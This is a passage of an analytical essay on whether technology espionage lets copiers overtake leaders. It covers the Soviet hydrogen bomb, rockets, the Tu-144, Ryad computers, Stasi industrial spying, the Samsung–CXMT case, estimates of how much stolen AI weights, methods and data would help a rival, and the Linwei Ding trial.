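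According to the essay, money will probably be a stronger motive than it was in the 1940s, because the penalties for stealing from a company are usually lower than those for betraying military secrets. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential AI files while involved with technology companies in China, shows that an insider can have commercial reasons to take secrets.

Some AI researchers also believe strongly in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The essay suggests that this belief could lead someone to pass on secrets, much as May perhaps justified his spying by the tradition of free exchange among scientists. But most open-source supporters publish their own work and steal nothing, so a company that treated the belief as a warning sign would mostly suspect innocent people.

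Like Groves, AI companies need scarce talent. The essay notes that private companies had nothing like the government's system of security clearances. It also warns that background checks could weaken a careful company, because less careful competitors would hire the people it turned away.

It warns most strongly against suspicion based on nationality, which it says is open to racist bias and can backfire, as it did with Qian. Such suspicion would also have been a poor way to find the atomic spies. A rule against hiring people born in the Soviet Union would not have kept out Hall, Greenglass, Koval or Seborer, who were born in the United States, May, who was British, or Fuchs, who was a refugee from Germany.

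## Has a copier ever passed the project it copied?

Copiers have sometimes passed the people they copied, but they also needed good work of their own. The clearest case is the United States, which took most of a century to pass Britain. The historian Doron Ben-Atar, quoted in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), argues that the United States became the world's leading industrial power by illicitly taking inventions from Europe. Around 1800, American spies toured Britain looking for new machines and for skilled workers who could run them. George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a scheme to obtain British textile secrets, according to *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025). But by the time American industry overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, the country also had a larger population, plentiful raw materials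 and many inventors of its own.

Most later copiers did less well.

| Copier | What it took | Did it draw level? | Did it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American industry, from about 1790 | British machine designs and skilled workers | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Early American ideas, many of them wrong | Nearly, by 1955 | Only on one narrow measure, in 1953 |
| Soviet long-range rockets | German technology, which the United States took too | Yes | Yes, in 1957 |
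| Soviet Tu-144 supersonic airliner | Documents about the Anglo-French Concorde | It flew first | No |
| Soviet-bloc mainframe computers | The design of IBM's System/360 | No | No |
| East German industry | About 150,000 pieces of information from the West | No | No |
| The Chinese chipmaker CXMT | Samsung's recipe for a memory chip, according to South Korean courts | Not yet | Not yet |

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

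A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, and it can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. When Klaus Fuchs last had contact with the American research in 1946, its main idea was a design later called the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would start a fusion reaction that spread through a mass of heavy hydrogen. The design did not work. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that Fuchs gave Moscow extremely detailed accounts of the American work. The Soviet Union ran a research programme on the same design, so his information may have encouraged some of its physicists to pursue it.

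In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that did work. It had a fission bomb at one end of a heavy case and a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other, and used the bomb's radiation to compress the capsule. The United States tested this design in November 1952. The explosion was equivalent to more than 10 million tons of TNT, but the device weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon.

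In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a different design, Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake," which surrounded a uranium core with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium and squeezed everything with conventional explosives. It yielded the equivalent of 400,000 tons of TNT, about a fifth of it from fusion. The bomb was small enough for an aircraft to carry, and the United States had not yet tested a version of its own design that was, so in that narrow sense the Soviet Union was ahead. But the first American hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry were about ten times as powerful for their weight. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test.

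Americans began arguing about how much Fuchs had helped the Soviet Union before they had tested a hydrogen bomb themselves. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that Fuchs's information was irrelevant or misleading, because the successful design was so different from the Classical Super. Teller thought the two designs were more alike, and pointed out that Fuchs had worked with John von Neumann on a design that used a form of radiation compression. Both men had a stake in the answer, because if Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a good start, the scientists who had opposed Teller's hydrogen bomb programme after the war had wasted an American lead.

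Newer evidence favours Bethe. The earliest known Soviet record of the two-stage idea is a memo from January 1954, with a sketch that puts a fission bomb at one end of a box and what looks like a layer cake at the other. Soviet designers therefore seem to have reached the idea by looking for a better way to squeeze the bomb they already had. Even after developing it, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Russian security services never claimed credit for the design, although doing so would have helped them discredit Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident.

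A few people still disagree. *The Nuclear Express*, a book described in the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), suggests that another spy may have given the secret away, partly because Lev Feoktistov, a member of the Soviet team, suggested that espionage unrelated to Fuchs had played a part. The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reports that some American experts thought Soviet scientists might have worked out the secret from the fallout of American tests. That would be spillover, since anyone with the right instruments can collect fallout.

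Fuchs may have done more to speed up the American bomb than the Soviet one. Just before the public learned of his confession, President Truman had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. Six weeks later Truman made it an all-out programme, a decision that the revelations definitely influenced, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

### Rockets in 1957

The Soviet Union passed the United States in long-range rockets. In August 1957 its R-7 missile flew thousands of kilometres across the country, and in October another R-7 launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The American Atlas missile did not fly its full range until November 1958.

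Both countries started from the German V-2, the first large ballistic missile. The United States got the better share, including Wernher von Braun, most of his senior engineers and parts for about a hundred rockets. The Soviet Union took over what remained of the factory and recruited or deported a less senior group of Germans. Its first large missile, tested in 1948, was a close copy of the V-2, and the Soviets learned how to manufacture rockets by building it. Sergei Korolev's engineers then moved on to their own designs, and the government sent most of the Germans home during the 1950s. The R-7 burned a different fuel and consisted of five rocket units strapped together, so it had little in common with a V-2.

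The two governments also had different priorities. The United States had bombers and air bases within reach of Soviet territory, and in 1947 it cancelled an early long-range missile project. The Soviet Union needed a missile much more because it had no such bases near America. Its designers expected the missile to carry a hydrogen warhead weighing several tonnes, so they built a very large rocket, which turned out to be excellent for launching satellites.

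The Soviet Union's lead in missiles did not last, because the United States was the first to deploy an intercontinental missile. This is also only partly a case of a copier passing its source. Germany had dropped out of the race in 1945, and the Soviet Union passed the United States, which had copied the same German rocket.

### The Tu-144

The Soviet Union spied on Concorde because it wanted a supersonic airliner before Britain and France had one. In 1965 France expelled the head of the Paris office of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, after catching him with documents about Concorde. The Soviet airliner, the Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde.

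The Soviet Tu-144 looked so similar to Concorde that Western newspapers nicknamed it "Concordski", but its wings, engines and control systems were different and mostly worse. Its engines needed afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust, to keep flying at supersonic speed, so it burned a lot of fuel and had a short range. The cabin was extremely noisy. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, killing 14 people. Aeroflot began carrying passengers on the aircraft in November 1977 and stopped after 55 passenger flights, when another Tu-144 crashed during a test. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, although it never recovered its development costs.

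Soviet officials could bring forward the Tu-144's first flight by giving the project money and a deadline. Making the aircraft reliable and economical was much harder and took years of testing and detailed engineering. In 1977, Soviet officials were still asking Lucas, a British company that had worked on Concorde's engine controls, for help with the Tu-144's.

### Copying IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same software. The Soviet Union had talented computer designers. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, their BESM-6 computer showed that Soviet technology could get close to the Western state of the art but not beyond it. Soviet planners nevertheless decided to clone System/360 in a project called Ryad. Five other communist countries joined the project in 1969, according to a CIA study.

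It is unclear when the planners decided this. The CIA study puts the final decision in 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet official had leaked it at least five years earlier. Either way, the first Ryad machines appeared only in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the successor to System/360.

Many people blame the decision to copy IBM's computers for keeping Soviet computing permanently behind. *RYAD*, a post on an internet forum, calls the decision "a tremendous blow" to Soviet designers, who then had to chase a design that IBM kept changing. A project that waits for a product to appear before copying it will always be behind by at least the time the copying takes. If copying takes eight years and the leader brings out a new generation every six, the copier will always be more than a generation behind.

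Some Russian writers defend the choice. According to a history published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Soviet designers already knew nearly all the ideas in System/360. The main exception was the eight-bit byte, the unit in which most computers now store text. In this account, the planners mainly wanted compatibility so that Soviet machines could easily exchange information with IBM's. Another of the museum's essays notes that a Soviet institute's 1966 report listed points in favour of System/360, so some computer specialists saw merit in the IBM design.

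The defenders are probably right that copying IBM was not the main cause of the lag. Soviet electronic components were years behind American ones, which would have held back any design. Planners also hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running by 1980, probably far more than Soviet factories could build. Copying may have given Soviet users more software than they would otherwise have had, but it removed most of the chance of getting ahead, because the best designers spent their time reproducing IBM's decisions.

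### What the Stasi's spies did for East German industry

East Germany provides much better evidence because its spies' records survived. The Stasi, its security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered. The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and several keywords. Companies could place orders with the Stasi. In November 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered some in 1988.

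Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of these items concerned office machines, computers and electronics. The two economists then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which is a measure of how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their main equation is roughly

$$\Delta \ln\frac{A^W}{A^E} = \rho\,\frac{S}{Y^E} + \eta P - \theta \ln\frac{A^W}{A^E} + \text{sector and year effects}$$

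$A^W$ and $A^E$ are West and East German productivity in a sector, and the left-hand side is the change in the gap between them over the next three years. $S$ is the number of items the Stasi received in the previous three years, and $Y^E$ is the sector's output in East Germany. $P$ is the difference in patent applications relative to output, a proxy for each country's own research. The last terms account for the size of the existing gap and for differences between sectors and years.

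The estimate of $\rho$ was −0.049, so a sector that received one standard deviation more information (1.4 items per million euros of output) narrowed its gap with West Germany by about 7 per cent over the next three years.

The Stasi might have sent more spies into sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson looked only at the information they would have expected from informants who were already active in 1970, and separately at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates, so the choice of sectors probably does not explain the result. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted productivity relative to West Germany in 18 other countries. It generally did not, as expected, since the Stasi did not share the information with those countries.

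Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent from spying. The study's 2017 working paper had implied a difference of only about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Either effect was small compared with the productivity gap, since West German industry was still almost three times as productive in 1989 by the working paper's figures.

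In electronics, the Stasi's main target, East Germany fell further behind West Germany. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that without espionage, which brought in thousands of stolen documents a year, the ratio would have reached 6.6.

Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already fairly close to West Germany, probably because its engineers there understood what they received. Most of the benefit also came from very few items. The 2.8 per cent of graded items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect. The grading was imperfect, though, since items rated low also seemed to help more than those rated average.

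Spying also reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patents. Glitz and Meyersson found that sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information was associated with a fall in patent applications equal to about half the East German average, although the estimate is imprecise. In their simulation, East Germany would have done more research of its own without espionage, which would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity.

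The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that East Germany's espionage programme ultimately failed, because secrecy was incompatible with good science and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson think it succeeded, because its economic return far exceeded its cost. They are judging it by different standards. East Germany got cheap productivity growth from its spies but did not build up the research it would have needed to move ahead.

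### Samsung and CXMT

A similar case is now before the South Korean courts. CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, began hiring former Samsung employees around 2016. Prosecutors accused several of taking the process for making Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM, a widely used type of memory chip. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, or more than $1 billion, developing the process, as Edser reports in *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment*.

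The central document was a "process recipe plan", which sets out the equipment a factory needs and the order and conditions for using it. A former manager, whom the courts identify only as Jeon, testified that CXMT's first version was far from complete. An engineer named Park had allegedly copied Samsung's specifications by hand onto 12 pages of notes. After Park joined, CXMT quickly produced a 615-step plan that barely changed afterwards, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy*. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to factory equipment all at once, which Jeon said nobody could do without being certain that the recipe would work.

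This suggests that the recipe reduced CXMT's risk as well as the amount of research it had to do, much as the stolen bomb design did for Soviet scientists. But the recipe worked only because CXMT could also buy the machines and had hired people who had used them.

Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reported that a court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026. He then confessed, and an appeal court cut the sentence to five years, partly because he had not worked directly on chip development (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*). His confession probably helped his appeal, so his account of what CXMT's executives knew deserves some caution. Park is still wanted by Interpol, other trials are under way, and CXMT did not immediately respond to Reuters.

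CXMT has not passed Samsung. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* puts CXMT's share of the world market at about 10 per cent. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that in April 2026 CXMT was still trying to enter the market for advanced memory used with AI chips, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate.

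### Can theft slow the leader down?

Theft could also help a follower overtake by weakening the leader. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage against American firms, 126 of them successful. China was the suspected beneficiary in about four-fifths. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were roughly 40 per cent lower than those of comparable firms. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the theft itself caused much of the damage.

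American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 per cent over ten years, but China's exports in the same industries showed no net gain. The fall in American exports seems too large for a few thefts to explain, and some of these industries may have been struggling for other reasons. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, theft can hurt a leader badly without helping the thief overtake it.

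Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where one technology can stay valuable for a long time. AI companies spend heavily on research and their methods become outdated quickly, so a single theft would probably do them less lasting damage.

### Seven cases are not many

The copiers that got ahead used what they took to build their own skills and factories, and then stopped copying. The Soviet rocket engineers also had a rival that gave long-range missiles a low priority. By contrast, the Ryad project and East Germany's electronics industry kept copying products that the leader was about to replace.

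This pattern fits the idea that overtaking depends on a follower's own research, but seven cases cannot establish it. Five of them come from the Soviet bloc, whose economies also struggled with many technologies they hadn't copied, so it is hard to tell whether copying or central planning kept these projects behind. Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember the Tu-144, for example, partly because it failed so publicly.

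The most serious problem is that the most successful thefts may still be secret. Kao and Tadepalli could count only detected and reported cases, and they quote a security researcher who believed that most victims rarely discover a break-in. A company that stole a rival's technology and then took the lead would have good reason to hide the theft, and after a few years its products might no longer resemble what it stole. Thefts that achieved nothing are also easy to miss, so nobody knows how often copiers succeed.

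## What could be stolen from an AI project, and how far would it carry a thief?

As with Samsung's recipe, a thief would need other resources to use anything they stole from an AI project, and most of it would lose value quickly. The table gives rough estimates of how much each of the main assets would help a thief.

| Asset | What the thief can do the next day | What else it needs | How long the advantage lasts |
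|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model | Suitable chips, and software to run the model on them | About four to seven months |
| Unpublished methods and code | Read them and plan a training run | Compute, data and time to test them | Probably some months, until rivals work them out |
| Training data and environments | Start training on them | Compute, and a model at the right level for the tasks | Longer for data than for environments |
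| Chip and cluster designs | Very little | Factories, suppliers and hardware engineers | Probably a few years |
| Tacit knowledge | Nothing, because no file contains it | The people who have it | Probably many years |

The evidence on how long the advantage lasts is much better for weights than for anything else.

### Model weights

Stealing a model's weights would give a thief the result of a training run that most followers could not afford. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that although the file can be terabytes in size, anyone with unrestricted access could copy it easily. The thief could then use the model for its own work, sell access to it, or train it further. But a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

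A stolen model soon goes out of date. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have been four months behind the best private ones on average. About four months after the theft, a thief could therefore download an equally good model for free. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A Chinese company that stole the best American model would gain about seven months on its domestic rivals, unless they stole it too.

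Stealing weights also moves the thief forward only once, without speeding up its later progress. Suppose again that the leader is at 100 points and gains 10 a month, while the follower is at 70 and gains 5. If the follower steals the leader's weights, it reaches 100 at once. Six months later the leader is at 160 and the follower is at 130, so the gap is 30 points again. Without the theft, it would have grown to 60.

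The follower could steal the leader's weights again every six months and catch up each time, but it would never get ahead that way. It also couldn't learn from the weights how to make the next model, because they don't include the reward rules or the failed experiments.

### Weights that can do AI research

A stolen model that can do AI research might also make the follower faster. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system makes one company's research two to three times as fast, and a successor makes it ten times as fast. Those speeds are assumptions, but AI systems do now contribute to AI development. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per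 cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that AI is making them more productive.

In the example above, a stolen model that doubled the follower's speed to 10 points a month would let the follower stay level with the leader. To get ahead, the follower would have to more than double its speed, which is difficult because the leader has the same model, more chips to run it on, and probably a better model in training.

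How much the leader gains from its extra chips is uncertain. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. If so, a leader with ten times as many AI researchers would be much less than ten times as fast, which would help the thief. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, as human researchers do, so a follower with far fewer chips would probably still be slower.

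A model stolen just before AI starts to do most of the research could be worth far more than one stolen a year earlier, even if the thief was equally far behind the leader in both cases.

### What stolen methods are worth

A stolen training method is no use until the follower trains a model with it, so its value depends on how much compute the follower has. Researchers often combine compute and methods into one quantity, effective compute, which is the amount of training compute multiplied by how efficiently the project uses it. The leader's advantage is then

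$$\frac{\text{leader's effective compute}}{\text{follower's effective compute}} = \frac{C_L}{C_F} \times \frac{a_L}{a_F}$$

where $C$ is each project's compute and $a$ is the efficiency of its methods. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and its methods are three times as efficient. Its advantage is thirtyfold. If the follower steals every one of those methods and uses them equally well, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

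A tenfold difference in compute is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z AI (then usually called Zhipu AI) combined. OpenAI's advantage over them was even larger.

The factor of three is much less certain. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much better the leader's secret methods are, but researchers have estimated how fast methods improve across the whole field. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

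If the leader's methods are six months ahead, its advantage in efficiency is the square root of the yearly figure. The last column of the table shows how much of the leader's total advantage stealing all its methods would remove. It counts the advantage in doublings of effective compute, because each doubling tends to raise capability by a similar amount.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a six-month lead in methods | Leader's total advantage with ten times the compute | Share removed by theft |
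|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 14-fold | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 33 per cent |
| 50-fold | 7.1-fold | 71-fold | 46 per cent |

Ho's best guess gives a factor of almost exactly three, as in the example. Even at the top of the range, stealing the methods removes less than half of the leader's advantage.

These estimates are heavily disputed. The ones Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for a much faster rate than Ho's, but Parker Whitfill has argued that growth might be as much as nine times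 slower than Ho estimated in an earlier paper.

The main problem is a lack of data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly everything right on older tests, so it is hard to compare models released several years apart. Small samples can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

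The gain from the theft can also be measured in months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If the leader's methods also become ten times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows 41-fold a year. A follower with a thirtyfold disadvantage is then about 11 months behind. Stealing the methods would reduce the disadvantage to tenfold and the lag to about seven and a half months, a saving of about three and a half months.

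### Methods that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that a method is often less useful to the follower than to the leader, whereas the example assumes it is equally useful to both. They trained small language models with the LSTM, an older network design, and with the transformer that replaced it, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at the smallest scale to 26-fold with thirty times as much compute, according to Ho's summary of the results.

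Suppose a stolen method behaves in the same way and makes the leader's training three times as efficient. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, the same method would make training only about 1.15 times as efficient. Even after the theft, the follower would have about 26 times less effective compute than the leader.

Most methods depend less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that many smaller improvements, such as better ways of adjusting the weights during training, helped about equally at every scale they tested. But most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

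A method may also work less well for the thief than for its inventor. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared models from the same company, adjusting for size and release date, and found that those near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of those models had specialised purposes, but the spread is so large that even the company that owns a method probably cannot count on getting the same result twice.

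Rivals often discover a secret method without stealing it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out the key advances and close the gap. DeepSeek did this with reasoning models about four months after OpenAI announced o1. A thief that took OpenAI's method on the day of the announcement would therefore have gained at most about four months on DeepSeek. It could have gained more by stealing the method earlier, while OpenAI was still developing it in secret.

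### Does espionage matter less if progress comes from scale?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stealing clever ideas would make little difference if the scaling hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, current techniques can produce AI that transforms the world if developers make the models large enough. A follower would then mainly lack chips and money, and no algorithm would be as valuable to a thief as the plutonium bomb design was to the Soviet Union. Spies might still pass on useful ideas about how to process data or assemble enough compute, and even strong believers in scaling accept that copying a large model takes a great deal of practical engineering.

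Mertens and colleagues used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of compute from progress shared by the whole field, advantages specific to one company, and other factors. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 30 to 85 per cent over the period, while its training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Progress shared by the whole field was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and company secrets contributed little to the rise.

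This supports the essay, but there are three reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The study left out reasoning models, which became central to AI progress at the end of the period. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten reasoning models they had, compute remained the largest factor but became less important. They also relied on outside estimates of training compute for the largest private models. Finally, a study of what drove two years of progress cannot show what separates two rivals at a single moment. If two companies have similar amounts of compute, the one with better methods may well lead, and stealing those methods could close most of the gap.

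Recent progress also seems to depend less on the size of training runs. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation.

A larger weakness is that the essay's argument applies to ideas and not to weights. A leader with ten times the compute can train a model that a follower could not train even with perfect knowledge of the leader's methods. A follower that steals the weights gets the benefit of that compute without paying for it. The scaling hypothesis is therefore only partly reassuring about theft, because the more progress depends on scale, the less stolen methods are worth and the more stolen weights are worth.

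Company secrets also matter more to projects that do not need the best model. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. This is compatible with the finding that many of the largest gains appear only at scale, because Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested network designs and training techniques, while Mertens and colleagues also count good data and larger models used as teachers among a company's advantages. For a project with little compute, a leader's data may therefore be worth more than its algorithms.

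### Training data and environments

Data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If efficiency really rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds such a large gain hard to explain by the models' designs, which are not that different. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other AI models for a particular purpose.

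Companies also train models in environments, which are simulated tasks that are graded automatically. An environment might contain faulty software and tests that pass only if the model fixes it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and environments, according to Epoch AI. A thief could use a stolen collection almost immediately and would save much of that money.

Environments stay useful for less time than good text, because a model learns from them only if they are at the right level of difficulty. With DeepSeek's training method, for example, a model answers each question 16 times and learns nothing from it if the answers are all right or all wrong. A leader therefore has to keep replacing environments that have become too easy for its models, but a weaker follower's models could still learn a lot from the discarded ones.

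Stealing the leader's training data also does not reveal why the leader chose it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that selecting training data may take tacit knowledge. A follower could train on the stolen data and still not know what to collect for its next model.

### Research taste

Tacit knowledge is the hardest asset to steal. The essay focuses on research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. It quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, on how doctoral students acquire this taste. A student proposes a problem, and the adviser's face shows at once whether it is good. After several years of this, the student can judge problems alone, using knowledge that no document records.

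The leader's best researchers may also have better research taste than the follower's best. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, reported that professors at Berkeley had better taste than advanced doctoral students, who in turn had much better taste than beginners. It is unclear whether gaps this large exist between the top researchers at rival companies. If they do, spies will find it very hard to help the follower catch up. A spy could try to write down what the leader's researchers know, or persuade some of them to move to the follower. But the follower might not fully trust these recruits, just as the Soviet Union did not fully trust spies such as Koval and Seborer.

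Research taste matters most to a follower that wants to overtake the leader, because after copying the leader's last project it has to choose the next one itself.

### Linwei Ding

Chip and cluster designs are at the centre of the best-documented theft from an AI company. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account. U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes what was in them:

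- The design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of the systems that contain them.
- Details of Google's systems built from graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip.
- The software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer.
- The design of a network card that moves data quickly inside these supercomputers.

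All of this concerned the machines that train and run AI models. The department did not list any model weights.

In mid-2022 Ding was also in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding told investors he was one of only ten people in the world who could do this. While he was in China working on his company, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he was there.

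Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google locked him out of its network after learning late that year that he had given a public presentation to investors in China. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in February 2025.

On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China*. Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets because Google had not protected them properly. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them.

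On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved, as the charge required, that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports Chhabria's view that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in late 2023 and wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure, but he had finished copying the documents months earlier. Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that by the time Ding applied, he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

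The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. According to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. Ding asked for home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge considered that too low for such a serious theft.

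On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry also objected to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

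### Did anyone benefit from Ding's theft?

The trial did not show that any rival of Google benefited. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. The jury did not have to decide between these accounts, because the charges depended on what Ding intended. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

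The State Department went further in October and said that Zhisuan had knowingly "engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft. No court has tested this accusation, and because of the word "or", it could be true even if Zhisuan gained nothing. The Straits Times reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models. Such a platform is far less than a copy of Google's supercomputer, and Zhisuan might not have needed Google's documents to build it.

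Zhisuan probably did not gain much from the documents. To use a chip design, a company needs a factory that can make the chip, and American restrictions limit what Chinese companies can buy or have made abroad. Software written for Google's chips would also need substantial changes to run on others. Ding's company was a new start-up, nothing like the enrichment programme that A. Q. Khan ran in Pakistan. A large Chinese company with its own chip designers could have made much better use of the documents.

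### Other insiders

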